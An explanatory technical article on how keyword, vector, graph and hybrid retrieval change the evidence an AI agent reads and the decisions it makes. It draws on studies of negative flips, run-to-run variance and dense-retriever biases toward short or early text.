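# How the choice of retrieval method shapes what an agent decides

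## How a retrieval method determines what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the output, and then answers, acts or calls another tool. Many agents work over collections of text that no model can read at once, such as a company's policies, a large code base or all of Wikipedia. These agents rely on a retriever, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) defines a retriever as a function that takes a question and a collection and returns a much smaller set of k texts. The paper's collection held about 21 million passages of 100 words each, and it gives 20 to 100 as a usual range for k. The model that answers the question is given only those k passages.

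Keyword, vector and graph search can return different passages for the same question because they select passages differently. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Vector search ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's, as estimated by a trained model. Graph search follows links between the people, products and places mentioned in the texts.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated bank help desk with 698 documents. One customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules for that card, combined with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it. The right action depends on a document that the customer didn't mention and that the agent has to find.

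### From question to decision

Early retrieval-augmented systems ran one search on the user's question and pasted the top results into the model's prompt. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which the model itself chooses what to search for, how many queries to send, and when the results are good enough. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies the prompt and tools and returns the results. It can put them directly into the conversation or write them to a file that the model has to open.

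Before it decides, the model reads a set of passages called the evidence packet, which is usually small. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a fact-checking system in which an ordinary search returns at most 40 candidates and the packet holds at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. When the system searches again, it reselects the whole packet, so a newly found passage can displace one that the verdict needed.

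An agent that sends a second query may recover evidence that its first search filtered out, but it has no reason to send one if the first results seem to settle the matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore go a little too far when they argue in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that later reasoning cannot recover evidence the search filtered out early.

A constructed example makes the steps concrete. A customer sends back a faulty heater 40 days after delivery, and a shop's support agent has to rule on the refund. It sends the query "refund for faulty heater returned after 40 days" to a collection of 200 passages. Three of them bear on the case, and a fourth happens to mention heaters:

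- The refund rule: "Goods returned within 30 days of delivery qualify for a full refund."
- The defects rule: "We repay the full price of any returned appliance that broke down in normal use, for up to a year."
- The recall notice: "Model HX-200 can overheat. Owners may claim a refund from the maker at any time."
- The heater guide: "Keep the heater at least a metre away from curtains."

### Matching words: BM25 and grep

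The standard formula for lexical retrieval, the technical name for keyword search, is BM25. It gives each passage a score by adding up contributions from the query words that the passage contains. Published versions differ in small ways; *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), a study of how to pick worked examples for language models, uses this one:

score(q, d) = sum over words t in q of: IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k1 + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl) ]

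Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in passage d, |d| is the length of the passage, and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight. A common form is log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)], where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms and a collection of 200 passages, a word that occurs in two passages gets a weight of 4.37, one that occurs in 40 gets 1.38, and one that occurs in 100 gets zero.

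The parameter k1 controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to the score. With k1 at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never reaches 2.2. At k1 = 0, only the word's presence counts. The parameter b corrects for passage length, since a longer passage will contain more occurrences of any word. There is no correction at b = 0 and full correction at b = 1. With b at 0.75 and k1 still at 1.2, the multiplier for a single occurrence is 0.71 in a passage of twice the average length and 1.26 in one of half the average. Typical settings are between 1.2 and 2 for k1 and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b, though the best values vary with the collection.

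For the heater query, assume that all four passages are of average length, so that a word that occurs once contributes exactly its IDF, and that the software ignores "for" and "after". Of the 200 passages, two contain "refund", two contain "returned", 40 contain "days" and one contains "heater". None contains "faulty" or "40". The refund rule then scores 4.37 + 4.37 + 1.38, or about 10.1. The heater guide comes next with 4.9, all from the rare word "heater", and the defects rule and the recall notice tie at 4.4. BM25 ranks the refund rule, with its 30-day limit, first because its wording is closest to the query's, and the formula doesn't measure whether that rule governs a broken heater.

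Grep, a standard command-line tool, is also lexical, but it finds every line that contains an exact string or pattern. A search for "HX-200" would find the recall notice, and a search for "refund" would return two passages in whatever order they appear in the files. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes grep as effective for exact strings but weak at ranking and inefficient over large collections. An agent can partly compensate by chaining commands. In an example from Li and colleagues, the output of one grep is fed into another to keep only lines with both words, and the agent then opens the file around a match. The agent isn't limited to a fixed list of top results, but it has to guess the right words.

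Researchers use the word "grep" loosely. Sen and colleagues' grep tool sorts its hits by number of matches, which is already a crude ranking. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the word to mean lexical search in general, which it measures with BM25.

### Matching meaning: embeddings

Word matching fails when a passage paraphrases the query. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is. A passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" would answer it, but uses "villain" instead of "bad guy". Dense retrieval, or vector search, avoids this problem by using an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The software encodes every passage in advance and stores the embeddings. It then encodes each incoming query and returns the passages whose embeddings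 are closest to the query's.

The encoder learns which questions and passages to place close together. In training, it is given questions, each paired with a right passage and several wrong ones, and adjusted until the right passage scores higher. Karpukhin and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produce embeddings of between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers.

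The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. To see it work on the heater, shrink the embeddings to two numbers, one for returns and payments and one for broken goods. Let the query be (0.8, 0.6), the refund rule (1, 0), the defects rule (0.6, 0.8) and the recall notice (0, 1). All of these have length 1, so only the products matter. The defects rule scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the refund rule 0.80 and the recall notice 0.60, with the heater guide somewhere below. Vector search puts the defects rule first, although it shares only the word "returned" with the query. (The numbers in a real embedding carry no such neat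 labels, which makes its rankings harder to explain than those of BM25.)

Whether dense retrieval or BM25 finds more answers depends partly on who wrote the questions. Karpukhin and colleagues found that, on questions people had typed into Google, dense retrieval returned a passage with the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%. They suspect this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions could see the paragraph and reused its words.

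Xue and colleagues show that changing only the wording of a query can reverse which retrieval method works better. They took one change to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and searched for the file it had edited. When the query was a description that a language model had written in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the file first and dense retrieval ranked it seventh. When the query was the programmer's original title for the change, BM25 ranked the file eighth and dense retrieval ranked it first. The words "DOC" and "docs" in the title had drawn BM25 towards documentation files. An agent writes its own queries, so its usual phrasing can affect what it reads as much as the retriever does.

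### Following links and merging lists

Graph retrieval starts from entities, such as people, places and products, and the relations between them, which software has extracted from the collection. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate it with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking the claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. By following the path from Acme to Mira to Alder, the system finds the passage about Mira's birthplace, even though that passage never mentions Acme. Their system uses the graph only to choose candidate passages, and the model still reads the original text. In the heater case, the graph might link the heater on the customer's order to the model number HX-200, and that number to the recall notice. Neither of the other methods ranks the notice first.

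Hybrid retrieval runs a lexical search and a dense search and merges the two lists. Their scores are hard to combine because the scales differ. BM25 gave the refund rule 10.1, while a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. Each list adds 1 / (60 + r) to a passage's total, where r is the passage's rank in that list, counted from one. A passage that ranks third in both lists scores 2/63 = 0.0317. A passage that ranks first in one and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so it places lower. The method favours passages that both searches rank fairly high over passages that only one ranks high.

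How strongly it does so depends on the constant 60. Cormack and colleagues tried values from 0 to 500 in a pilot and found 60 close to the best, though they judged the choice "not critical". That seems right on average, since their measure of ranking quality stayed between 0.207 and 0.215, but the choice can matter for a single query. With the constant at 0, the passage that came third twice would score 0.67 and the one that came first and tenth would score 1.10, which reverses their order.

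Fusing the two heater lists gives the refund rule a score of 0.0325, because it ranks first in one list and second in the other. The defects rule ranks at best third in one and first in the other, which gives it at most 0.0323. The hybrid therefore also puts the refund rule, with its 30-day limit, on top, by 0.0003.

There is good evidence that merging lexical and dense search generally helps. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that reciprocal rank fusion beat either method alone on most datasets, and that a weighted sum of the two scores could do better still with the right weight. The alternative is to choose a method for each query. *Corpus2Skill* (2026), for instance, told a search agent to use BM25 for exact terms and product names, dense retrieval for conceptual questions and the hybrid by default. But Xue and colleagues tried trained classifiers, language-model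 judges and a routing rule fixed in advance, and none of them could predict which retriever would do best on a given query. Their queries were all about code, but the result favours the hybrid default in *Corpus2Skill* over its rules for when to use BM25 or dense retrieval.

### How much of the list the model gets

Systems often use a reranker, a second model that rescores the candidates in the ranked list before they go into the evidence packet. An encoder processes the query and the passage separately, so the software can embed millions of passages in advance, whereas a reranker processes the two together. Zhang and colleagues' reranker is a language model that takes the query and one passage, and the score depends on how likely "yes" is as its next word compared with "no". The model must run once for each candidate, so systems only rerank the top few dozen. For a query about a faulty heater,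 a good reranker might well score a rule about broken appliances above a general time limit, but it can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

Then comes the cutoff. Retrieval depth, written k, is the number of top-ranked passages that the system keeps. With k = 1 and no reranker, the constructed heater case comes out like this:

| Method | Passage in the packet | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
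| Keyword search (BM25) | Refund rule | Refuse, since 40 days is over the limit |
| Vector search | Defects rule | Pay the refund |
| Graph search | Recall notice | Send the customer to the maker |
| Hybrid of keyword and vector | Refund rule | Refuse |

The customer, the heater and the model are the same in every row. With k = 4, the methods can stop disagreeing. Keyword search would return the refund rule, the heater guide and the two passages tied for third. Vector search would return the same four in a different order, and a graph search that adds linked passages to an ordinary candidate list could return them too. The agent would then read the general limit, the exception for defects and the recall, and its decision would depend on how well it reasons about them. But a real collection would hold more pages that mention refunds, and those could displace some of these four passages.

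In *CredWise* (2026), a system for assessing credit risk, BM25 ranked the right policy section first for 71.4% of 28 test questions, in the top three for 85.7% and in the top five for all of them. An agent given only the top result would have read the wrong section for eight questions. The policy has only nine sections, so the perfect top-five score is weak evidence of how BM25 would perform on larger collections.

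Hybrid search has another depth setting, the number of entries it takes from each list before merging them. Zhang (2026) points out in *Top-K Is Not a Budget for Hybrid Retrieval* that a passage just beyond that cutoff in one list gets zero from that list, even though its real contribution is unknown. For example, suppose one passage ranks first in the dense list and 60th in the lexical list, and a second ranks 40th in both. If the system reads 50 entries from each list, the first passage scores 0.0164 and ranks below the second, which scores 0.0200. If it reads 100, the first passage scores 0.0247 and ranks above the second.

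Zhang found no depth that suits every case. On one collection of web passages, increasing the depth from 20 entries to 5,000 improved the ranking for one set of test queries, from 0.654 to 0.681 out of 1, and worsened it for another, from 0.642 to 0.624. Those sets have only 43 and 54 queries, but the best depth also changed, from 50 to 5,000, as a collection of COVID-19 papers grew and the queries stayed the same. A depth tuned at launch may therefore not suit the collection a year later.

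Giving an agent more text can make it perform worse. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 bank documents into the prompt, the best models completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that had to search. These were models from early 2026, and newer ones may handle long prompts better. Still, the irrelevant documents clearly hurt performance, which is a reason to keep packets short and therefore to choose their contents carefully.

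### Evidence, decision and direction

Three separate questions must be answered before a difference in search results can show that an agent is biased by its search tool. An experiment can answer one of them and leave the others open.

The easiest question to check is whether the methods return different evidence. This requires running the same queries through each retriever and comparing the packets. In the heater case, the methods return different evidence at one depth but not at another, so a comparison means little unless it reports the depth k.

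A difference in what an agent reads may not change its decision. If two help pages both state the 30-day limit, an agent that reads either one will refuse. A changed decision also doesn't prove that the evidence caused the change, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Pavlíček and colleagues found that an identical request sometimes got a different verdict when they ran it again. A fair test holds the model and the prompt fixed, changes only the retriever, and repeats each run often enough to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

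An agent that gets poor results can rephrase its query and search again. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) suggests that this is why dense retrieval's advantage in single searches did not carry over to its agent. Shi and colleagues, whose agents could search without a limit, expect the choice of retriever to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

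Switching retrieval methods can change decisions in both directions or consistently in one. Suppose that the shop replaces keyword search with vector search, and that out of 1,000 refund claims, 50 change from refusal to payment and 50 change the other way. The refund rate stays the same, but 100 customers get a different answer. If all 100 had changed to refusal, the shop would in effect have a stricter refund policy that nobody had chosen. To tell these situations apart, someone has to compare the decisions claim by claim and count the changes in each direction. For a shift to be consistent, one retriever must also rank texts higher for some feature, such as their length, their style or the side they take, when the other does not. Researchers can test for this by varying the feature while keeping a passage's meaning the same, and checking whether its rank changes.

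## What is gained and lost when keyword search is replaced

Most comparisons of retrievers report an average over many queries. That average can rise while some queries that used to work stop working, and on those an agent would read worse evidence. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in image classification, where a "negative flip" is an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) applied the idea to search by replacing BM25 with three other retrievers and checking, query by query, what each switch gained and lost.

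Two of the replacements, BGE and E5, are dense retrievers. The third, SPLADE, still matches words, but it uses a language model to weight each word and can add related words that the text doesn't contain. The queries come from three public test sets that list the relevant passages for each query. Natural Questions has 3,452 questions that people typed into Google, HotpotQA has 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and FiQA has 648 questions about finance.

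### Preserved, fixed and broken queries

A retriever serves a query at depth k if at least one relevant passage is among its top k results. After a switch, each query belongs to one of four groups:

- Preserved: BM25 served the query and the replacement does too.
- Fixed: BM25 failed and the replacement succeeds.
- Broken: BM25 served the query and the replacement fails. This is the negative flip.
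- Unchanged failure: neither retriever serves the query.

The negative-flip rate is the share of BM25's successes that the replacement loses:

negative-flip rate = broken / (preserved + broken)

Take E5 on Natural Questions at k = 10. BM25 served 1,600 of the 3,452 queries. E5 preserved 1,537 of them and broke 63, so the rate is 63 / 1,600, or 3.9%. It also fixed 1,422 of the 1,852 queries that BM25 had missed. That is a net gain of 1,359 queries, with about 22 fixed for each one broken. (E5's training data included Natural Questions, which flatters it on this set.)

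Irankhah and Arif ran 45 such comparisons, with three replacements, three test sets and five depths. In every comparison, the replacement served more queries than BM25 but failed on some that BM25 had served.

### How many queries break

The negative-flip rate depends heavily on the depth and the test set. Each cell in this table runs from the lowest of the three replacements to the highest:

| Test set | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
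|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6–37.5% | 3.9–6.1% | 1.6–2.3% |
| HotpotQA | 8.6–10.2% | 1.9–2.4% | 0.7–0.9% |
| HotpotQA, every relevant passage required | undefined | 12.3–17.3% | 8.3–12.3% |
| FiQA | 18.0–23.0% | 9.2–12.4% | 2.4–5.8% |

At k = 1, a query counts as broken even if the relevant passage has only moved from first place to second, where an agent that reads ten passages would still see it. Each column covers a different group of queries, because BM25 serves more of them as k grows, from 517 on Natural Questions at k = 1 to 2,347 at k = 50. The number of broken queries falls as well as the share, with BGE breaking 194 of the 517 at k = 1 and 55 of the 2,347 at k = 50.

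The queries on which BM25 only narrowly succeeds are often the most likely to fail when another method replaces it. On FiQA at k = 10, BGE failed on 3.6% of the queries for which BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, and on 20.0% of those for which BM25's first relevant passage ranked sixth to tenth. HotpotQA shows the same pattern (1.5% and 7.6%), but it is barely present on Natural Questions.

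The stricter HotpotQA row, which requires both passages, is probably closer to what an agent needs, since one passage won't answer a question that combines two facts. BM25 served 2,432 queries at k = 10 under this rule, down from 6,484 under the looser one, and the replacements broke 298 to 420 of them. Retrieving more passages also helped much less, with BGE breaking 331 queries at k = 5 and 301 at k = 50. BGE still fixed far more queries at k = 10 than it broke (2,180 against 334).

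Any change to a search engine reshuffles some results, so Irankhah and Arif also tested two small adjustments to BM25. Replacing BM25 broke several times as many queries as adjusting it. On Natural Questions at k = 10, lowering k1 from 1.5 to 1.2 broke 20 of the 1,600 successes and lowering b from 0.75 to 0.65 broke 23, while the three replacements broke between 63 and 97. On HotpotQA, each adjustment broke 9 queries, compared with 125 to 156 for the replacements. On FiQA, the adjustments broke 2 and 4, compared with 28 to 38 for the replacements.

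Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, split nearly 49,000 web queries by the rarity of their words and found that dense retrieval beat BM25 on average even where the words were rarest. Rare words, such as names and model numbers, therefore may not explain the losses from replacing keyword search, even though BM25 matches them exactly and an embedding can fail to distinguish them. The dense model had been trained on queries of the same kind, so a collection full of unfamiliar part numbers could still give a different result.

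A second set of experiments suggests that rates like RAGFlip's also occur beyond its three test sets. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) compared BM25 with a smaller version of BGE on seven sets and reported how many queries each one served in its top ten. On FiQA, both served 41.5% of the queries and BM25 alone served another 6.3%. BM25 therefore served 47.8% in total, which gives a negative-flip rate of 13.2% (6.3 / 47.8), close to RAGFlip's 9.2 to 12.4%. Across all seven sets, the same calculation gives rates between 0 and 13.5%.

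Neither set of figures shows what a switch to the best current retriever would break. RAGFlip's three replacements date from 2021 to 2023. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrievers on a broad benchmark and scored BM25 at 0.427 out of 1, the large BGE model at 0.528 and the best retriever, NV-Embed-v2, at 0.612. A stronger retriever may well break fewer queries, but a higher average doesn't guarantee it. The comparison also depends on which implementation of BM25 is the baseline. Chauhan and Agarwal tested two common ones on a collection of COVID-19 papers, and they scored 0.656 and 0.459.

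### What merging the two lists saves and costs

A hybrid that keeps BM25 alongside the new retriever should prevent many of the query failures that a full replacement causes. Irankhah and Arif tested this with reciprocal rank fusion, which merges the two retrievers' lists by rank, and kept the packet at ten passages.

On Natural Questions, fusing BM25 with E5 cut the broken queries from 63 to 12 but also cut the fixed queries from 1,422 to 1,009, so it saved 51 queries and lost 413. On HotpotQA, fusing BM25 with BGE saved 119 queries and lost only 46. The trade-off was probably worse on Natural Questions because the retrievers were less evenly matched. E5 served almost twice as many queries there as BM25, so weighting the two lists equally let many poor BM25 results push out good ones. On HotpotQA, BM25 was nearly as good as BGE.

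Another option is to give the model each retriever's top ten passages. This breaks no queries, since every passage BM25 found is still in the packet, and it keeps all the fixes. But the packet can grow to 20 passages, so a fair comparison is with a single retriever that also returns 20. On Natural Questions, the two top tens together served 3,022 queries, while E5 alone served 3,140 at k = 20. On HotpotQA, the two top tens served slightly more than BGE alone, 7,231 against 7,187. Keeping BM25 therefore avoids losing queries it already served, but a single retriever returning as many passages can serve more in total.

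Chauhan and Agarwal found a similar trade-off in the order of the results. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the relevant documents. Reciprocal rank fusion did worse than dense retrieval alone on five of their seven test sets and better on the two where BM25 and the dense retriever were about equally good. A weighted sum of scores gave the best average with 70% of the weight on the dense retriever, and at that weight it beat dense retrieval on average on all seven sets. Yet it lowered the score of 8 to 21% of queries. A hybrid is supposed to protect the queries that only BM25 had served, but for 87 to 95% of them the weighted sum ranked the relevant documents worse than BM25 had.

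These results limit the case for hybrid search as a default. Merging the lists with equal weight makes sense when the two retrievers are close in quality, which a team can only learn by testing both on its own collection.

### From a missing passage to a wrong answer

When a dense retriever misses the passage marked as relevant, the agent may still get useful evidence, because the lists of relevant passages are incomplete and the retriever can return a good passage that nobody has marked. Hofstätter and colleagues looked at 472 queries for which BM25 had ranked the marked passage first and a dense retriever had left it out of its top ten. People judged the dense retriever's top passage relevant for 64% of these queries. For a less carefully trained model, the figure was 53%.

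The problem gets worse as retrievers improve. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) used questions from short conversations to examine packets of five documents, none of them marked. A language model judged that 28% of these packets still held the answer with a basic BM25 retriever, and 72% with a strong hybrid. A small model's answers support that judgment. With the three weaker retrievers, it answered 62 to 67% of the questions correctly from packets judged to hold the answer, and 23 to 30% from the rest. Without documents, it got only 1% of the first group of questions right. Some of the losses in RAGFlip are therefore probably not real.

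Irankhah and Arif also checked whether the broken queries led to wrong answers. For every HotpotQA query that each replacement had broken at k = 10, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, first BM25's ten passages and then the replacement's. They did the same with an equal number of preserved queries for comparison.

| Replacement | Broken queries | Right answer became wrong | Same change among preserved queries |
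|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 143 | 24 (16.8%) | 6.3% |
| E5 | 156 | 33 (21.2%) | 1.3% |
| SPLADE | 125 | 19 (15.2%) | 7.2% |

The answer changed from right to wrong in only 15 to 21% of the broken queries, or 0.3 to 0.5% of the 6,484 queries that BM25 had served.

The main reason for the gap is that the model had already failed on 78 to 84% of the broken queries with BM25's passages, so it had few right answers to lose. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, 76 became wrong after the switch. The model also failed on 72 to 80% of the preserved queries with BM25's passages, which suggests that the task was hard for it overall. A stronger model would have more right answers to lose, but it might still get some of them right from its own knowledge or the remaining passages, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

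The 0.3 to 0.5% also leaves out the preserved queries, some of which went wrong too. The rates in the last column are low, but each replacement has more than 6,300 preserved queries. If the samples are typical, preserved queries would add roughly 80 to 460 wrong answers, many more than the 19 to 33 from broken ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 to 9 cases per replacement, and the samples also contain 6 to 14 answers that the switch corrected. An agent's answer can change even when a relevant passage stays in the packet, perhaps because a second passage it needed is gone. Counting broken queries misses those changes, and a test with one small model on one set of questions can't show how common they are elsewhere.

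### Telling a retrieval effect from noise

A fixed retriever returns the same list whenever it gets the same query over the same collection, so one run is enough to count broken queries. Answers, however, vary from run to run. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) presents a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and tests the effect of removing, one at a time, components that run after the ranking is finished and can't affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first still changed by as much as 2.4 points, because the language model produced a new ranking each time. Anyone who didn't know how the system worked could have mistaken that change for a real improvement.

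To measure how a change in retrieval affects answers, a study can repeat each condition and count only the disagreement beyond that found between repeats. Ning (2026) did this in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, an August 2026 audit of how answers change as a collection grows. The system ran one search per question and gave the top eight documents to a language model. Ning kept the model, prompt and retriever fixed and enlarged the collection of web pages from one part to seven. The model answered each question twice with the small collection and twice with the large one. A second language model judged whether each pair of answers meant the same thing, without being given the correct answer or told which collection each answer came from.

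For each question, this gives one pair of answers from the small collection, one pair from the large collection and four pairs that cross between them. The measure is:

excess disagreement = disagreement across conditions − average disagreement within each condition

On 400 questions from Natural Questions, two answers agreed 89.13% of the time when they came from the same collection and 78.88% when they came from different ones. Growing the collection therefore added 10.25 points of disagreement, and about half of the disagreement across collections would have occurred anyway. On 200 questions from TriviaQA, agreement was 96.75% within collections and 94.63% across them, a difference of 2.1 points.

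The correction matters even more if answers count as different whenever their wording differs. By that measure, 81% of the answers on Natural Questions differed across collections, but 75% of the repeats also differed.

Average accuracy would have shown little of the change. It fell by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong. The clearest changes in decision were on 40 of the 400 questions, where the agent gave one answer both times with the small collection and another both times with the large one.

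Most answers stayed the same even though the two packets shared only 1.19 of their eight documents on average. This is only partly reassuring, because the model could often answer these general-knowledge questions unaided and was slightly more accurate with no documents at all. An agent that has to apply a shop's refund rules can't rely on memory in the same way. The audit's method also applies to a switch from BM25 to dense retrieval, but its percentages don't carry over, because it changed the collection and kept the same retriever.

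Ning gave the model identical documents in both repeats. An agent that writes its own queries may also search differently each time, which adds variation. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions to a working agent for product documentation, ten times each. It found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For the 18.5% that succeeded in some runs but not others, comparing one run before a switch with one run after it could suggest that the switch had fixed or broken a query when it had no effect. Live search engine results can also change. *DR Tulu* (2025), a study of research agents, reports that Google returned noticeably different results when the same 100 queries were repeated a week later. For such agents, each repeat has to include the searches as well as the final answer.

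Suppose a company wants to know whether replacing retriever A with retriever B changes its agent's decisions. It runs 1,000 refund claims through the agent twice with A, and the two runs disagree on 7% of them. It then runs the claims with B, and the decisions differ from those with A on 11%. If two runs with B also disagree on 7%, the disagreement beyond run-to-run variation is 4 points, or about 40 claims rather than 110. If two runs with B disagree on 13%, the average disagreement between runs with the same retriever is 10%, which leaves a difference of only 1 point. The company therefore needs repeat runs with both retrievers. It also needs enough claims, because with only 100, a 4-point difference would be four claims, which could easily be chance.

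## The kinds of text and the viewpoints that dense retrievers favour

Switching from BM25 to a dense retriever can push an agent's decisions in one direction if the dense retriever consistently favours one kind of text. Researchers have found that dense retrievers tend to favour short passages and text that comes early in a document, and that many favour machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. They can also return passages that lean towards one gender or political side, and the answers then lean the same way.

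### Documents that differ in one feature

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measures these preferences with pairs of documents that differ in a single feature. The researchers built the pairs from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". A template turns each fact into a question, here "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" The researchers kept only questions that a single sentence of the article answers. They could then move that sentence, cut the text around it or change how it spells a name without removing the answer.

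One question in the test of length is which series "Lost Verizon" is part of. The first document is a single sentence describing it as an episode of *The Simpsons*. The second opens with the same sentence, then gives the air date and the plot. Both answer the question, so a retriever that scored them only on that would give them equal scores.

For each feature, the researchers built 250 pairs of documents, subtracted one document's score from the other's, and divided the average difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic. With that many pairs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The t-statistic measures how consistent a preference is, but not how many places a passage gains in a ranking.

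The dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer at the start rather than the end, repeated the name in the question, or spelled that name exactly as the question did. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with 200 pairs per feature and six retrievers, five of them used in the original tests. The average absolute t-statistic was 15.6 for length, about 8.9 for spelling, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Length also stood out in ordinary searches. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval failures and noted a long document in 33 and a late answer in two.

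A further test combined these features. In each pair, one document gave the name in the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned it again without answering the question. The other document had the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the 250 pairs.

That result looks worse than it is because the document containing the answer is unusual. In the published example, a description of a Nigerian town includes one sentence about a video game. An embedding represents the whole text, which here is mostly about the town. Few real passages look like that, so the test is better evidence of how someone could exploit a retriever than of how often one fails.

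The effect on answers was large. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it read the document with the answer, but did about as well with the foil as with no document. The researchers also added to the foil a false sentence naming Electronic Arts as the publisher of a Ubisoft game. Five of six retrievers ranked this version above the true document every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. Accuracy was 34% lower with this version than with no document. The model read only one document at a time, though. An agent with ten passages might also see the true one and notice the conflict.

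### BM25 has preferences too

Neither team tested BM25, but its formula shows how it treats the same four features:

| Feature | BM25 | Dense retrievers in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short passage | Higher score, by an amount that b controls | Higher score |
| Answer near the start | No effect | Higher score |
| Repeated name | Higher score, up to a ceiling that k1 controls | Higher score |
| Same spelling as the query | Counts only exact matches | Higher score, but variants also count |

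BM25 would very probably also rank the foil above the document with the answer. Suppose the foil is half the average length and contains the name three times, while the document with the answer is twice the average length and contains it once. With k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.75, each word in the name adds 1.76 times its IDF to the foil's score and 0.71 times its IDF to the other document's score. A match between "publisher" in the question and "published" in the answer would not close that gap.

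The foil test therefore gives no reason to keep keyword search. Early placement is the only one of the four preferences that switching to dense retrieval clearly introduces. BM25 already has the other three, but an engineer can see them in its formula and adjust two of them.

### Position in newer models

Most of the retrievers in these tests date from 2020 to 2023. The newest, ReasonIR-8B from 2025, was included only in the foil test, where it scored the 8.0%. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer or widely used embedding models for position bias. Their benchmark covers ten languages and records where in the document each query's answer lies. They compared the ranking score at the best position with the score at the worst, and grouped documents by length so that a general weakness on long texts would not look like a preference for early positions.

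In PosIR's tests on documents of up to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process), models scored 18% lower on average when the relevant text was in the worst position than when it was in the best. For documents of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens, the gap was 41%. It grew from 12% to 34% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but only from 14% to 22% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Most models did better when the relevant text came early. NV-Embed-v2, which came first in Velev's comparison of 33 retrievers, did better when it came late, and its gap reached 81%. PosIR doesn't test for a preference for short passages, so it leaves open whether newer models still favour them as strongly.

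Training data can explain why retrievers favour different parts of a document. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained four versions of each of eight language models as retrievers. One version learned from questions answered at the beginning of a document, one from questions answered in the middle, one from questions answered at the end, and one from an even mix. Every model came to favour whichever position it had trained on. For answers near the very start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. For answers far from the start, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones.

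The even mix cut the gap between positions by 56 to 87% compared with the worst of the other versions, with little or no loss in average quality. But skewed retrievers can score higher on common benchmarks. On FEVER, a fact-checking set whose evidence mostly comes early, the retrievers trained on early answers averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357, so a developer who chose a model by its score on such a benchmark would choose a skewed one.

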